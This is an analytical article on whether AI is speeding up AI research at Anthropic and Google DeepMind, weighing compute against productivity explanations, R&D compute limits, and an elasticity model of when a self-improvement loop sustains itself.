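Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its R&D compute for each quarter since early 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows how the company divides its compute at one point in time, which isn't enough to tell whether the research share has risen. METR had planned to check the division between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it.

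### What it means for limits on R&D compute

Tadepalli's split and METR's 80 percent can both be right because they are answers to different questions. In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic expanded its R&D compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Neither the higher productivity nor the extra compute would have come without AI's help, so AI is responsible for both in that sense. But a large part of the acceleration also depended on the extra compute.

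A regulator deciding whether to limit R&D compute needs to know what would happen without the extra compute. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports such limits. In the table above, if researchers are 2.5 times as productive but R&D compute stays on its old path, the overall speed-up falls from 1.7 to 1.3.

A strict limit on R&D compute would slow progress more at first. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 90 percent cut slows software progress to about 35 percent of its previous rate, and progress recovers fully once AI makes the staff 6.6 times as fast. How long the slowdown would last depends mainly on σ, so we can't determine it from the evidence that compute caused much of the faster progress.

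The effect also depends on how the rule defines R&D compute. AI agents run on chips too, so a limit that covers both agents and experiments would slow research more than these figures suggest. If the limit covers only experiments, developers can run more agents instead.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind also uses AI heavily in its research, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article on the news site Decrypt, reported that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

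But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's article *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true. Easy improvements run out, so research effort has to grow just to maintain the old pace, and AI could contribute a lot while the index rises as steadily as before. DeepMind also released several models between the two statements, and AI may have helped more with those. The October account is stronger evidence about the pace of progress because it reports a measured trend, while a general remark in an interview can't show how much faster the company is moving.

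Differences between companies fit the view that AI's help caused the acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI* judged DeepMind's models substantially worse at coding and research than its rivals' and guessed that the company gained less speed from them, though it noted that DeepMind's staff might be using Anthropic's models. A developer with weaker agents reported little or no acceleration, while Anthropic, whose agents are among the best, nearly doubled its pace.

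But the same pattern fits Tadepalli's account, because Anthropic's compute spending has also grown unusually fast. DeepMind directly cites compute and money in its explanation for Argon. The two companies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which cause mattered more.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, progress won't necessarily keep speeding up. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, provided that the acceleration compounds. It compounds only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement at least as large.

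Cunningham and colleagues work out when this happens. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs, such as people and training compute. In their main model, this requires a product of three elasticities to exceed 1:

r × u × s > 1

- r is the return to research, or how much algorithms eventually improve, in percent, when research effort rises by one percent.
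- u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- s is the number of index points gained when the efficiency of algorithms rises by one unit of natural logarithm, about 2.7-fold.

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They take s to be about 6.5, based on how models' scores relate to their training compute. The product then exceeds 1 if u is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

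If u is 15 percent, a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15 percent. That eventually makes algorithms 15 percent more efficient, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more point. If u is lower, each round brings a smaller gain than the last and the acceleration fades, while a higher u makes the gains grow. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive to keep the gains from shrinking.

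The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. If Anthropic's researchers have since become four times as productive, as they said in a survey, u is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9 percent per point. The product is then about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain of 2.5 times would give a u of 6 percent, and the effect on all research effort is smaller still because labour is only one input.

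The pace could double even with a product below 1, because AI can move research to a higher speed without setting off gains that feed on themselves. But the calibration doesn't rule out that the loop is close to sustaining itself, or already past that point.

The 9 percent figure for u is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness rose sharply. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, u would have been 17 percent over those points, above the threshold. The return to research, r, is just as uncertain. With Ho's estimate of tenfold software progress a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so even the average u would exceed it.

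That figure is probably too high, because the condition assumes that training compute stays fixed, while part of past software progress came from larger training runs. In the extreme case where better algorithms are useless without more compute, s falls to zero and the loop stops. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that developers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they expected runs to grow. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different algorithms.

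The loop could also work for a while and then stall. Suppose a training run has two parts that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that part ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient, but further improvements to that part can never make the run more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and the acceleration of 2026 might be one.

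They cite a METR test that shows how gains can run out. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but almost stopped finding them once they had spent a few thousand dollars in a run. Returns to human labour held up much better, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The test covered one narrow task, and the curve for the agents came from a single run.

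### Adding compute paid for by revenue

The 15 percent threshold leaves out the route that Tadepalli considers so important. A better model brings in revenue, which pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their graph of inputs, and the condition becomes a sum of three parts:

software loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

The software loop is the earlier product, and every other part adds to it. The whole system can therefore sustain an acceleration even if better software alone couldn't.

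Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the new parts, which depend on five more elasticities. A rough calculation of their size can use 0.56 for the software loop and an exponent of 0.45 for compute in research, leaving out data. If additions to the stock of chips rise in proportion to the budget, the sum exceeds 1 once each index point increases the budget by about 5 percent. If u is only 5 percent, the required budget increase per index point is about 7 percent.

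AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. The model implies progress of about 16 index points a year at the old growth rates, so revenue grew about 7 percent per point. On these figures, the combined loop could already be strong enough or fall just short.

But many customers were only starting to use the models, so revenue would have grown even if the models had stopped improving. The true effect of one more point must therefore be smaller. Most of the leading companies' spending also comes from investors, who can expand a budget faster than customers do or withdraw their money before the models get worse. For the industry as a whole, the loop can go only as fast as the supply of chips and power grows. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect the economic loops to be slower than the one that runs through software.
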